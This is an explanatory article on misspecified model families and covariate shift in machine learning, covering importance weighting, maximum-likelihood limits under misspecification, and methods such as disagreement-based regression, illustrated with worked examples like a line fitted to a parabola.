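# Well-specified and misspecified model families in machine learning, and whether expressive models close the gap

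## What is a well-specified model family?

A machine learning method picks a rule for turning inputs into outputs from a collection fixed in advance, such as all straight lines or every setting of the weights in a particular neural network. This collection is the method's *model family*, which learning theorists also call a *hypothesis class*. The family is *well-specified*, or "realizable" in learning theory, if it contains the process that generates the data. Otherwise, it is *misspecified*.

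A misspecified family can still predict well when new inputs resemble the training inputs, because a function close to the true one predicts almost as well. Misspecification becomes a problem when the inputs change, as when a hospital adopts a diagnostic model that another hospital built on its own patients. Many of the mathematical guarantees for that situation assume a well-specified family. One proposed remedy is to use families rich enough to contain the true function or a close approximation to it, such as kernel methods (which build functions from a measure of similarity between inputs), large neural networks, or even the set of all computer programs.

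### Fitting a line to stopping distances

Suppose someone wants to predict how far a car travels before it stops, given its speed when the driver sees an obstacle. The input $x$ is the speed and the output $y$ is the distance. The data come from a *true distribution* $P(x,y)$, which describes how often cars go at each speed and how much the distances at each speed vary because of differences in tyres, rain and reflexes. The *training distribution* is the distribution of the recorded examples, and the *test distribution* is the distribution of the cases where the predictor is used.

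A *loss* function puts a number on each mistake. For distances the usual choice is the squared difference between prediction and outcome. What one wants is a low average loss over the whole distribution, but nobody can compute that average without knowing the distribution. *Empirical risk minimization* makes do with the average over the $n$ training examples and chooses

$$\hat f=\arg\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(f(x_i),y_i),$$

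where $\mathcal F$ is the family and $\ell$ the loss.

Suppose a car's true average stopping distance is $3s+s^2$ metres, where $s$ is its speed in tens of kilometres per hour. This formula is invented but not far from real cars. The family of all straight lines is then misspecified, because no straight line matches this curve. Given plenty of data from cars travelling at 20 to 60 km/h, with all speeds equally common, least squares gives approximately the line $11s-14.7$. Within that range, the line is never more than 2.7 metres from the true average, but at 120 km/h it predicts 117 metres when the true average is 180. Fitting a line to speeds between 80 and 120 km/h instead gives $23s-98.7$, which is just as accurate within its own range but predicts a stopping distance of minus 53 metres at 20 km/h.

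Each of these lines is the *best approximation* for its own speeds, meaning the member of the family closest to the truth under a stated distribution of inputs. In *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, Steinhardt gives the same example of a line fitted to part of a parabola. He points out that no line extrapolates well there unless the new inputs stay within the range the data covered.

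*Models as Approximations I* (2014) points out that misspecification depends on the range of the inputs, and that an approximation is more likely to look correct over a narrow range. If stopping distances scatter by several metres at every speed, an error of 2.7 metres could easily go unnoticed in a small dataset of town driving.

Sugiyama and Kawanabe's textbook chapter *Introduction and Problem Formulation* (2012) assumes that practical models are misspecified "to a greater or lesser extent", because people rarely know enough in advance to choose a correct one. It sets aside hopelessly wrong models, such as a straight line fitted to a wildly fluctuating function, and concentrates on models that are approximately correct.

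### Right about the mean, wrong about the rest

"Contains the truth" is loose talk until one says which truth. A joint distribution of inputs and outputs splits into two factors,

$$P(x,y)=P(y\mid x)\,P(x),$$

and Buja, Berk and colleagues (2016), in *Models as Approximations II*, build their treatment of regression on that split. The factor $P(y\mid x)$ is the distribution of outputs at a given input. The factor $P(x)$ describes how often each input turns up.

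The weakest requirement on a model family is that it contain the function that gives the average output at each input, the *conditional mean*. Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024) use this requirement in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* and call a family that meets it realizable. In the car example, the family of all quadratics meets this requirement.

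Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, use a stricter definition, which requires the family to contain the true $P(y\mid x)$ in full. Suppose we add bell-shaped noise to the quadratics, with the same spread at every speed. If real distances scatter more at high speed, this family has the right mean but the wrong distribution. It can still predict the average distance, but it can't provide a following distance that suffices 99 times in 100 on the motorway, because a single spread for all speeds will be too small there.

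A correct joint distribution also requires a correct $P(x)$. A model might predict the correct distribution of stopping distances at every speed but misstate how often people drive at each speed. This error doesn't affect predictions of distance from speed, but it would make accident records generated by the model less realistic.

So a misspecified family can still be useful. Monfort, Trognon and Gourieroux (1984), in *Pseudo Maximum Likelihood Methods*, studied estimators that maximize a likelihood from a family that need not contain the true distribution, and proved a necessary and sufficient condition for them to recover the parameters of the mean. The familiar example is a model that assumes Gaussian noise with constant variance. Fitting its mean by maximum likelihood is equivalent to least squares, and the conditional mean minimizes expected squared error whatever shape the real noise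 has.

Buja and colleagues define well-specification for single quantities. A slope, for instance, is well-specified if its value does not depend on the distribution of inputs. This requires the conditional mean to be linear but places no condition on the noise. The definition is useful here because dependence on the input distribution causes problems when that distribution changes.

### Three sources of error

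A predictor can fall short of the best possible one for reasons that have nothing to do with the family. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, separate the reasons by comparing four functions: the best predictor of all, $f^*$; the best one in the family, $f^*_{\mathcal F}$; the member $f_n$ with the lowest loss on the training data; and the function $\tilde f_n$ that the computer actually returns. With $E(f)$ for the expected loss of $f$, the excess loss is

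$$E(\tilde f_n)-E(f^*)=\underbrace{E(f^*_{\mathcal F})-E(f^*)}_{\text{approximation}}+\underbrace{E(f_n)-E(f^*_{\mathcal F})}_{\text{estimation}}+\underbrace{E(\tilde f_n)-E(f_n)}_{\text{optimization}}$$

*Approximation error* arises when the family does not contain the truth. *Estimation error* arises because the sample is limited and may fit the wrong member best. *Optimization error* arises when the training algorithm stops before it reaches the lowest training loss. Each term is an average over the random draw of the training set.

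Longer optimization reduces only optimization error. More data reduces estimation error. For a family that is linear in $d$ parameters, a simple bound on estimation error is proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $n$ is the sample size, so four times the data halves the bound. A larger family lowers approximation error but tends to raise estimation error. More data doesn't change approximation error, because it compares two fixed functions.

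Misspecification error therefore differs from overfitting, which happens when the family is too rich for the amount of data and noise determines which member is chosen. With enough examples, that noise averages out. Steinhardt illustrates the difference with his parabola example, where there is more than enough data to determine a line. A million more recordings of cars in town would give the coefficients of $11s-14.7$ to more decimal places, but the prediction at 120 km/h would still be about 63 metres short. Amortila and colleagues describe the corresponding term in their own bound as an error that "does not decay with larger sample sizes".

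*Assumption Lean Regression* (Berk, Buja and colleagues, 2018) splits the gap between an observation and the best line into *nonlinearity*, the distance from the line to the true mean, and *noise*, the distance from the true mean to the observation. At 40 km/h, the true mean is 28 metres and the line gives 29.3. For a car that took 33 metres to stop, the gap of 3.7 metres consists of 5 metres of noise and −1.3 metres of nonlinearity. A better family could remove the nonlinearity, but the noise would remain even if we knew the true curve, so it does not count as excess loss.

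Buja and colleagues explain that when the family is correct, the fitted lines vary from one sample to the next only because of noise. Lines from a misspecified family would vary even without noise, because each sample contains a slightly different set of speeds and therefore different points on the curve.

### What maximum likelihood converges to

Many methods, including the standard training of language models, predict a probability distribution instead of a single number. The usual loss is then *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability (or probability density) that the model gave to the observed outcome. Minimizing average log loss is the same as *maximum likelihood*, which means choosing the member of the family under which the observed data are most probable.

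If the family contains the true distribution, maximum likelihood finds it as the data grow, under fairly mild conditions. If not, there is no true parameter to find, but there is still an answer to the question of where the procedure ends up. Write $g$ for the true density and $f_\theta$ for the family's member with parameter $\theta$. The *Kullback-Leibler divergence*

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(g\,\|\,f_\theta)=\mathbb E_g\!\left[\log\frac{g(X)}{f_\theta(X)}\right]$$

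measures how far $f_\theta$ is from $g$. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are the same (it is not a distance in the strict sense, because swapping $f$ and $g$ generally changes it). Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), a set of lecture notes, gets the result in two steps. By the law of large numbers, the average log-likelihood of $\theta$ on the sample approaches $\mathbb E_g[\log f_\theta(X)]$. And that expectation equals

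$$\mathbb E_g[\log g(X)]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(g\,\|\,f_\theta).$$

The first term does not depend on $\theta$, so the $\theta$ that maximizes the likelihood also minimizes the divergence. Under some regularity conditions, maximum likelihood converges to the member of the family closest to the truth in Kullback-Leibler divergence, provided that member is unique.

The closest distribution in a model family may still be far from the true one. Suppose the intervals between buses cluster tightly around ten minutes and someone fits an exponential distribution, which suits events that happen at random moments. The maximum-likelihood fit matches the average interval, so with more data it approaches the exponential distribution with a mean of ten minutes. That distribution puts nearly 10 percent of intervals below one minute, when in fact none are that short.

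White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, credits Huber (1967) with very general conditions under which the estimate converges to a well-defined limit even when the family does not contain the truth. White added a unified framework with tests for detecting misspecification. White also warned that the limit may or may not equal the quantity the analyst cares about, and that the standard significance tests are no longer valid. The estimate can also fail to converge to the best approximation in the family, and White's later monograph, by Shalizi's account, covers forms of misspecification under which this happens.

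When the model predicts outputs from inputs, the divergence is an average over inputs:

$$\mathbb E_{x\sim P_{\text{train}}}\!\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,f_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right].$$

Inputs that are common in training largely determine which member of the family is closest. If the distribution of inputs changes, a different member may be closest.

### When only the inputs change

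*Covariate shift* is a change in $P(x)$ that does not change $P(y\mid x)$ ("covariate" is the statistician's word for an input). For example, when drivers leave town for the motorway, their speeds change but the relation between speed and stopping distance stays the same. Daily rain during the test period is not covariate shift if the model has no input for the weather, because stopping distances are then longer at the same speed.

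The standard measure of such a shift is the *density ratio*

$$w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{test}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)},$$

which is how many times more likely an input is in the test distribution than in the training distribution. If 2 percent of the training cars and 40 percent of the test cars drive faster than 80 km/h, with the same mix of speeds within that group, the ratio is 20 for every speed in it. (One well-known correction, importance weighting, multiplies each training example's loss by this ratio.) If no training car exceeded 60 km/h, the ratio at motorway speeds is infinite. Sugiyama and Kawanabe rule that out by assumption, as do Amortila and colleagues, who require a single finite ceiling on the ratio.

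Berk and colleagues give an example of how covariate shift and misspecification can together mislead an analyst. In their example, income in some industry depends on education through the same curve for men and women, but the two groups have different distributions of education. An analyst who fits a straight line to each group will find different slopes, because the groups lie on different parts of the curve, and may wrongly conclude that education affects income differently for men and women. If the true relation were a straight line, both groups would give the same slope.

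### The argument for very expressive families

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) discusses this contrast in a section on systems that meet inputs unlike their training data. Amodei and colleagues wanted such systems to perform well on those inputs, or at least to recognize when they perform badly. They offered a three-step argument as a possibility worth investigating, without proof that it works.

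Under covariate shift, a well-specified model family has a single member that is best for both the training and the test distribution. Tian (2024) explains why in *Lecture 3*. The true conditional distribution has the lowest expected log loss at every input, so it also has the lowest average loss under any distribution of inputs. Amodei and colleagues say that the remaining problem is the variance that comes from a finite sample, but they call the covariate shift assumption itself very strong and untestable.

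Models are often misspecified in practice, but Amodei and colleagues suggest that highly expressive families might overcome this. Their examples are reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces (the spaces of functions that kernel methods search), sufficiently expressive neural networks, and Turing machines (idealized computers that can run any program). Seven years later, Ge and colleagues similarly argued that modern applications use models with so many parameters that the setting becomes "approximately" well-specified.

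Even if the family consists of all Turing machines, any finite amount of data only allows learning among machines up to some *description length*, the number of bits it takes to write the machine down. If the machine that describes the real process is longer than that, the learner is back in the misspecified case. There may also be no Turing machine that describes the process.

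## How does the choice of family matter when the inputs change?

When a family contains the true conditional distribution, a learner with plenty of data can usually ignore covariate shift. The true distribution has the lowest expected log loss at every input, because any other member's excess loss at that input is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is never negative. It is therefore best at both 30 km/h and 130 km/h, whatever the mix of speeds. With squared loss, the same holds for the conditional mean. For linear regression, Tian bounds the squared error on the new inputs by the irreducible noise plus a term proportional to $1/n$, even though all $n$ training examples come from the old distribution.

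The argument shows that the truth is a best member under every input distribution, but not that it is the *only* best member on the training inputs. This makes no difference in the family of quadratics, since a quadratic that agrees with the truth at three speeds agrees with it everywhere. In the family of all functions, however, a function can match the truth on every training input and still differ from it elsewhere.

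### The price of a shift when the family is right

A finite sample leaves errors in the fitted parameters, and a shift can make those errors more costly. Ge and colleagues worked out how much more costly for families with a fixed number $d$ of parameters. Let $\hat\beta$ be the maximum likelihood estimate from $n$ training examples, computed without weights and without a look at the test inputs. Its *excess risk* $R(\hat\beta)$ is its expected log loss on the test distribution minus that of the true parameters. For large enough $n$, they prove that

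$$R(\hat\beta)\ \le\ c\,\frac{\mathrm{Tr}\big(\mathcal I_T\,\mathcal I_S^{-1}\big)\,\log(d/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-2\delta$, where $c$ is a fixed constant and $\delta$ is a small number that sets the tolerated chance of failure.

The matrices $\mathcal I_S$ and $\mathcal I_T$ are the *Fisher information* under the training inputs ($S$ for source) and the test inputs ($T$ for target). Fisher information is the average curvature of the log loss at the true parameters. Where the loss curves sharply, a small parameter error raises it a lot, so the data determine that combination of parameters precisely. The inverse $\mathcal I_S^{-1}$, divided by $n$, is roughly the variance of the estimate, and $\mathcal I_T$ measures how much each parameter error raises the loss on the test inputs. The trace $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and here it adds up these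 increases over all directions. Without a shift, the two matrices are equal, so $\mathcal I_S^{-1}\mathcal I_T$ is the identity and its trace is $d$.

Suppose an output depends linearly on two independent features that both average zero, with bell-shaped noise of variance 1. In this case the Fisher information is a diagonal matrix that contains the variances of the features. If those variances are 1 and 0.01 in training and 1 and 1 in the test, then

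$$\mathcal I_T\,\mathcal I_S^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&100\end{pmatrix},\qquad \mathrm{Tr}\big(\mathcal I_T\,\mathcal I_S^{-1}\big)=101.$$

Without the shift the trace would be 2, so the shift means the learner needs about fifty times as many examples to reach the same accuracy. Almost all of the extra examples are needed because the second feature barely varied in training. With 10,000 examples, the standard error is 0.01 for the first slope and 0.1 for the second. An error of 0.1 in the second slope hardly affects the training loss, because that feature is nearly always close to zero in training, but it has its full effect on predictions for the test inputs.

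If the features in this example are Gaussian, the ratio of test density to training density is unbounded. When the second feature equals 1, which is a typical value in the test data but ten standard deviations from the mean in training, the ratio is about $3\times10^{20}$. A bound that depended on the largest density ratio would be useless here, but the theorem doesn't require the ratio to be bounded.

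It even covers some cases of pure extrapolation. Suppose the family for stopping distances is all quadratics, the noise has the same known spread at every speed, and the recorded cars travel at 20 to 60 km/h while the test cars travel at 80 to 120 km/h. The trace rises from 3 to about 1,076, so an analyst needs roughly 360 times as many low-speed recordings to predict high-speed distances as accurately as low-speed ones. Enough low-speed recordings would make the quadratic accurate at high speeds, but no number of them would do the same for a straight line.

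Ge and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For any method and any given small neighbourhood of parameters, some true parameter in that neighbourhood gives an average excess risk of at least $\mathrm{Tr}(\mathcal I_T\mathcal I_S^{-1})/(50n)$, again once $n$ is large enough. This holds even if the method knows both input distributions exactly, so no use of unlabelled test inputs can beat plain maximum likelihood in this worst-case sense by more than a constant factor (and the logarithm in the upper bound).

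The guarantee can require a very large sample. In the paper's linear example, the training features have mean 0 and variance 1, and the test features have a different mean. When the two means are far apart, the sample size at which the guarantee begins grows like $d^3$, where $d$ is the number of features. For a thousand features, that is on the order of a billion examples. The paper's threshold for logistic regression grows even faster, though it may not be tight.

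The theorem also assumes that the training loss has a single minimum and that $\mathcal I_S$ is invertible. Ge and colleagues relax the first assumption for one model, phase retrieval, in which $\beta$ and $-\beta$ give identical predictions. Large neural networks generally violate both assumptions, because many different weight settings compute the same function. This weakens Ge and colleagues' suggestion that the result matters more as models grow, since making a network family larger may bring it close to the truth but also takes it outside the conditions of the proof. They list learning without those conditions as future work.

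### A straight line fitted to a parabola

In a simple misspecified case, the truth is $y=x^2$ without noise, the family consists of straight lines, and the training inputs are uniform on $[0,2]$. Substituting $x=1+u$ gives $x^2=1+2u+u^2$. A line can match $1+2u$ exactly. The remaining $u^2$ has no linear trend on this range, and the best constant for it is its average, $1/3$. Even with unlimited data, the least-squares line is therefore $1+2u+\tfrac13$, or $2x-\tfrac23$.

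| Test inputs uniform on | Mean squared error of $2x-\tfrac23$ | Best line there | Its mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $[0,2]$ | $4/45\approx0.089$ | $2x-\tfrac23$ | $4/45\approx0.089$ |
| $[1,2]$ | $4/45\approx0.089$ | $3x-\tfrac{13}{6}$ | $1/180\approx0.006$ |
| $[2,3]$ | $214/45\approx4.76$ | $5x-\tfrac{37}{6}$ | $1/180\approx0.006$ |

When the inputs move to $[1,2]$, the fitted line's error doesn't change, so someone tracking it would see nothing unusual. But another line in the same family would have a sixteenth of that error. On $[2,3]$, the fitted line has 856 times the error of the best line, an extreme case of what learning theorists call *misspecification amplification*.

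The best line for $[1,2]$ fits that range as well as the best line for $[2,3]$ fits its own, because a parabola's slope changes at the same rate everywhere. So a family can contain a close approximation for every range of inputs and still give very poor predictions if the learner chose a member using data from a different range. If the true function were a straight line, the same line would be best in all three rows.

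### Importance weighting

Importance weighting, which multiplies each training example's loss by the density ratio $w(x)$, works because the training density cancels:

$$\mathbb E_{\text{train}}\big[w(x)\,\ell(f(x),y)\big]=\int p_{\text{train}}(x)\,\frac{p_{\text{test}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}\,\mathbb E\big[\ell(f(x),y)\mid x\big]\,dx=\mathbb E_{\text{test}}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big].$$

With enough data, minimizing the weighted training loss is the same as minimizing the test loss. On the parabola, with test inputs on $[1,2]$, the test density is 1 and the training density is ½, so the weight, which is the ratio of test to training density, is 2 on $[1,2]$ and 0 on $[0,1)$. The learner therefore fits only the data on $[1,2]$ and obtains $3x-\tfrac{13}{6}$, the best line for the test.

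The method fails for test inputs on $[2,3]$. The test density is zero at every training input, so every weight is zero and every line has the same weighted loss. The cancellation above requires the training density to be positive wherever the test density is positive, but the training density is zero beyond 2.

Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, showed that the density ratio gives the best weights for a misspecified family as the sample size goes to infinity. Equal weights are best for a correct family. With moderate sample sizes, the best weights lie between the two.

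Kanamori and Shimodaira give an example in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), a collection edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues. The true curve is $x^3-x$ with a little noise, and the family again consists of straight lines. The training inputs follow a bell curve centered at 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the test inputs follow one centered at 0 with a standard deviation of 0.3. With unlimited data, the unweighted line would have a slope of 0.5, but the best line for the test inputs has a slope of −0.73, so the unweighted line slopes the wrong way for those inputs. With 100 training points, the weighted fit was close to the line that ordinary least squares gave on 100 fresh points from the test distribution.

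### What the weights cost

Weighting makes the fit depend on fewer examples. In the earlier case where 2 percent of training cars and 40 percent of test cars drive faster than 80 km/h, each fast car gets a weight of 20 and each slow car a weight of about 0.6. Among 1,000 recordings, the 20 fast cars carry 40 percent of the total weight. If the losses on individual cars are independent and have equal variance, the weighted average over all 1,000 is about as noisy as a plain average over 120.

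Whether weighting the examples helps depends on how many there are. If the parabola has noise with a standard deviation of 3 and the test inputs stay on $[1,2]$, the unweighted line has an excess error of $1/12$ over the best line there, which more data does not remove, plus about $18/n$ from the noise. The weighted line has no permanent excess, but it uses only half the examples, so its error from the noise is about $36/n$. Below roughly 216 examples, the unweighted line has the smaller error.

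Kanamori and Shimodaira therefore use partial weights $w(x)^\lambda$, where $\lambda=0$ means no weighting and $\lambda=1$ means full weighting. They choose $\lambda$ with an information criterion, which estimates the test loss by adding a penalty for variance to the weighted training loss. For the cubic curve, this gave $\lambda=0.56$. In a separate simulation with 1,000 repetitions, the chosen $\lambda$ was, as it should be, near 0 when the family almost contained the truth and closer to 1 as the misfit grew.

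For misspecified families, Ge and colleagues prove that the excess risk of weighted maximum likelihood also falls in proportion to $1/n$, with the excess now measured against the best member of the family on the test distribution. The remaining error of $1/180$ on the parabola would therefore not count as excess. This proof does need a ceiling on the density ratio. The trace in the bound becomes $\mathrm{Tr}(G_wH_w^{-1})$, where $H_w$ is the curvature of the loss on the test inputs and $G_w$ is an average that contains the squares of the weights, so a few very large weights can dominate the bound.

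When the family is correct, the trace for the weighted method is never smaller than the trace for plain maximum likelihood. If the truth on $[0,2]$ were a line and the test inputs lay on $[1,2]$, the trace would be 4 for the weighted method and 2 for plain maximum likelihood, because the weighted fit discards half of the usable data. The comparison is far worse for weighting in the two-feature example, where plain maximum likelihood needs fifty times the data but the average squared weight is infinite.

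Their claim that weighting is optimal under misspecification is much narrower than their result for correct families, because it holds for input distributions and families that they constructed for the proof. They also show that plain maximum likelihood converges to the wrong answer in some misspecified cases where weighting converges to the right one, as happens with the parabola.

All of this assumes that the density ratio is known, but in practice one has to estimate it, usually from unlabelled test inputs. In *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift*, Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues (2007) consider it naive to estimate the two densities separately and then divide, and instead estimate the ratio directly. In the 2009 collection, Ben-David objects that no finite sample can give a reliable estimate of the ratio unless one restricts the possible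 distributions. If so, weighting replaces an assumption about the relation between inputs and outputs with one about the inputs.

The choice of family also affects where to collect data. If a straight line is correct on $[-1,1]$, a classical design puts half of the measurements at $-1$ and half at $1$, since points far apart determine a slope most precisely. If the true function is $x^2$, the outcomes at both ends equal 1, so the fitted line is flat at 1. Its mean squared error over the whole interval is $8/15$, six times that of the best line. Kanamori and Shimodaira report that this design performs poorly under misspecification.

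### Reweighting as a test of the family

If the best member of a correct family is the same under every input distribution, then reweighting the training data should barely change the fitted parameters. White used this idea in 1981 to test for misspecification. *Robust Learning under Uncertain Test Distributions* (Wen, Yu and Greiner, 2014) recounts White's result that, for least squares with independent noise and a correct family, the weighted and unweighted fits approach the same limit for any fixed set of weights. A difference too large to be sampling error is therefore evidence of misspecification. A line fitted to the parabola has a slope of 2 without weighting and 3 with all the weight on $[1,2]$.

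Some sets of weights expose the misfit better than others. Weights symmetric about $x=1$ leave the slope at 2 and move only the intercept. If the relation is linear up to $x=2$ and bends afterwards, no reweighting of data from $[0,2]$ can reveal the bend.

Wen and colleagues assume that almost every family is wrong on real data and ask whether the error matters for the shifts someone expects, a more practical question than White's. They begin with three ways a line can be wrong. In the first, the truth is a cubic curve and a line fits well only on a short interval, so weighting could help a lot if the test inputs concentrate there. In the second, the truth is slightly curved but the best line stays close to it everywhere, so no shift within that range can do much harm. In the third, the truth is a line except at a single input, such as a cancer patient whose tumour disappeared spontaneously.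 This exception does no harm unless the test population is full of such patients.

A member of the family *pointwise dominates* if its expected loss is at least as low as that of every other member at every input. Under log loss, a correct family always has such a member. The converse fails trivially, because a family with only one member has a pointwise dominator, however bad that member is. A family of lines fit to a parabola has no pointwise dominator, because some line matches the parabola exactly at any given input, but no line matches it at all inputs.

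Because pointwise domination is so rare on real data, Wen and colleagues replace it with a game. The learner chooses a member $f_\theta$ of the family to make the loss small. An adversary chooses weights on the training examples to make it large:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{w\in\mathcal W}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w(x_i)\,\ell(f_\theta(x_i),y_i).$$

The weights must average 1, and the set $\mathcal W$ contains the shifts that the user considers possible. It might allow different proportions of men and women, or smooth changes in the density of the inputs. A member is a *dominant strategy* if it has the lowest loss, or ties for it, under every choice of weights in $\mathcal W$. If one exists, importance weighting is unnecessary for those shifts, at least with plenty of data. Otherwise, every member is strictly worse than some other member under at least one allowed shift.

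Wen and colleagues test for a dominant strategy by fitting the family twice, once in the ordinary unweighted way and once by solving the game, and comparing the two worst-case losses. The test relies on a theorem that, under mild conditions on $\mathcal W$, if any dominant strategy exists, the unweighted fit is one too. A dominant strategy also has the lowest possible worst-case loss, so if the two losses differ, no dominant strategy exists. There may be no dominant strategy even when the losses are equal, but Wen and colleagues call such cases contrived and met none in their experiments.

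Suppose we fit a line to the parabola on $[0,2]$, and the adversary can put all the weight on either half of the interval. The unweighted line $2x-\tfrac23$ has an error of $4/45$ on each half. No line has a lower worst-case error, because the error on the worse half is at least the average over both halves, which this line minimizes. The test therefore finds no difference, even though $3x-\tfrac{13}{6}$ is far better on the right half. If the adversary can choose among four quarters instead, the unweighted line has a worst-case error of about 0.110, and the slightly higher line $2x-0.625$ reduces it to 0.091. The test's result therefore depends on how finely the user divides the inputs. Wen and colleagues say something similar about their experiments, where the test would have found no problem with any dataset under a very weak adversary and a problem with every dataset under a very strong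 one.

The first experiment applied the test to 500 artificial data points on $[-1.5,2]$. When the true function was a line, the two worst-case losses stayed close at every adversary strength tested. When it was a cubic curve, a moderately strong adversary was enough to separate the losses.

Wen and colleagues then ran their test with linear models on eight public classification datasets, fuel consumption data for cars from three cities, and the survival times of 1,523 cancer patients. The losses differed significantly for a liver disorders dataset and for the cars. When they replaced the linear family with a richer one built from Gaussian kernels, the differences were no longer significant. However, several of these datasets have only a few hundred rows, and a test on so few can easily miss a real difference.

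Weighting lowered the test loss on the two datasets the test had picked out. On the datasets where a linear model already did well, weighting did not significantly improve the loss and sometimes raised it. These results agree with the theory, but only the car data came with a natural shift. For the classification datasets, Wen and colleagues built the shifted test sets from their own adversary's weights, which makes the agreement less surprising.

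### Would a richer family make weighting unnecessary?

The significant differences disappeared with the richer family, so Wen and colleagues suggest that revising the model can be a good alternative to weighting, but they did not compare the two remedies' test losses. Several contributors to the collection by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues had already disagreed about whether a richer family can replace weighting.

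Storkey argues that the benefit of weighting is computational. A weighted line is a local model of the region where the test inputs lie and does not account for most of the training data, so using it in effect means switching to a different family. Someone who wanted to model the whole relation would choose a family that can fit all of the data, such as a Gaussian process (a method that puts a probability distribution over functions). With such a family, giving a data point less weight only makes the learner less certain. Storkey accepts that a simple local model can take less computation, since there is no point in computing parameters for regions where nobody will make predictions.

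Sugiyama replies that a family can also be too rich. Its estimates then vary too much from sample to sample, so people compare several families and keep the one with the lowest estimated error. Some of the candidates will be misspecified, since the comparison is meant to rule those out. Under covariate shift, the usual estimates of error, such as cross-validation (fitting on part of the data and checking on the rest), are badly biased for misspecified families. On this view, even someone who ends up with a correct family needs weights to choose it. This seems right where the test inputs overlap with the training inputs. Where they don't, weighted cross-validation has the same problem as weighted fitting, because there are no training examples to weight.

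Gretton's experience supports Storkey's view. With plenty of data and careful cross-validation, weighted and unweighted training differed fairly little, and weighting did not always help. Weighting helped more when people deliberately used a simpler model than cross-validation would suggest, because they wanted to interpret it or had few examples. Shimodaira describes such choices as routine in molecular evolution. Models there keep getting more complicated, but DNA data accumulate faster, so the models remain clearly wrong relative to what the data could reveal. Researchers keep using them because they care about what the parameters mean.

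Ben-David objects that covariate shift is a nearly empty assumption if the family may contain any function, because training and test inputs rarely coincide and an unrestricted function can take any value at unseen inputs. In Ben-David's example, the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label depends only on the hundredth decimal digit. That digit gives the label 1 for every training input and 0 for every test input. The relation between input and label never changes, and the family of all functions contains it, yet the rule "always answer 1" is perfect in training and wrong on every test input. The guarantee of Ge and colleagues excludes this case by requiring an invertible $\mathcal I_S$, so the training inputs must carry information about every parameter of the family.

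## How much harm can a slightly wrong family do?

A line fitted to part of a parabola fails elsewhere partly because no straight line is close to the whole curve. Amortila and colleagues study a much milder case, in which the family contains a predictor $\bar f$ that is within $\varepsilon$ of the true conditional mean at every input. Its mean squared distance from the truth is therefore at most $\varepsilon^2$ under any distribution of inputs, so covariate shift would have little effect on a learner that found $\bar f$.

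They assume that the density ratio never exceeds $C$ and that the learner knows nothing about the test inputs, which rules out importance weighting. The family $\mathcal F$ is finite, and all predictions and outcomes lie between −1 and 1. Empirical risk minimization with squared loss then returns a predictor $\hat f$ whose mean squared distance from the truth on the test inputs satisfies

$$R_{\text{test}}(\hat f)\ \le\ c\left(C\varepsilon^2+C\,\frac{\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{n}\right)$$

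with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $c$ is a fixed constant. The proof first bounds the error on the training distribution. Since $\bar f$ has an error of at most $\varepsilon^2$ there, the predictor with the lowest training loss can't be much worse. The shift then multiplies this error by at most $C$.

The second term is estimation error. The first is misspecification amplification, and it remains however large $n$ is.

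### A tie on the training data

Amortila and colleagues use a family of two predictors to show that the first term is not just the result of a crude proof, even though the family contains a predictor without it. With $C=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the training inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and the outcome at every input is a fair coin flip, 0 or 1, so the true mean is 0.5 everywhere. The good predictor always predicts 0.55. The bad one correctly predicts 0.5 except on inputs below 0.01, where it predicts 1. All test inputs lie below 0.01.

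| Predictor | Error below 0.01 | Error elsewhere | Mean squared error in training | Mean squared error in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Bad | 0.5 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.25 |

The two predictors have the same training error. If the bad one answers 0.999 instead of 1, its training error is slightly lower, and empirical risk minimization with unlimited data selects it. Its test error is about 100 times the other's, because the test distribution consists entirely of the 1 percent of training inputs on which its error is large. In the training average, slightly smaller errors on the other 99 percent offset that large error.

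Some obvious alternatives fail too. A method allowed to average the two predictors would weight them equally, which gives 0.775 on the test inputs and a squared error of about 0.076, still thirty times that of the good predictor. Minimizing the largest training error instead of the average would work in this example but fails in others. Suppose the outcome is 1 a quarter of the time and the family's two members always predict ¼ and ½. Once a 1 appears, the largest error is ¾ for the correct prediction of ¼ but only ½ for the other, so the method chooses the wrong one from then on.

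### Disagreement-based regression

The bad predictor can only win because of its many small savings, so Amortila and colleagues propose to ignore small differences. Their method, *disagreement-based regression*, compares every candidate $f$ with every rival $g$ in the family. It discards the training inputs on which the two predictions differ by less than a threshold $\tau$, and on the remaining inputs it subtracts the rival's squared loss from the candidate's. A candidate's score is its worst result against any rival, and the method returns the candidate with the lowest score:

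$$\hat f=\arg\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \max_{g\in\mathcal F}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb 1\{|f(x_i)-g(x_i)|\ge\tau\}\,\Big[(f(x_i)-y_i)^2-(g(x_i)-y_i)^2\Big].$$

With $\tau=3\varepsilon=0.15$, the two predictors in the example differ by too little to count on 99 percent of the inputs, which leaves only the inputs below 0.01. On those, the bad predictor's squared error is 0.25 and the good predictor's is 0.0025, a difference of 0.2475. Averaged over all training inputs, the bad predictor's score approaches $0.01\times0.2475\approx0.0025$. The good predictor's score is zero, from the comparison with itself, so the method returns the good predictor.

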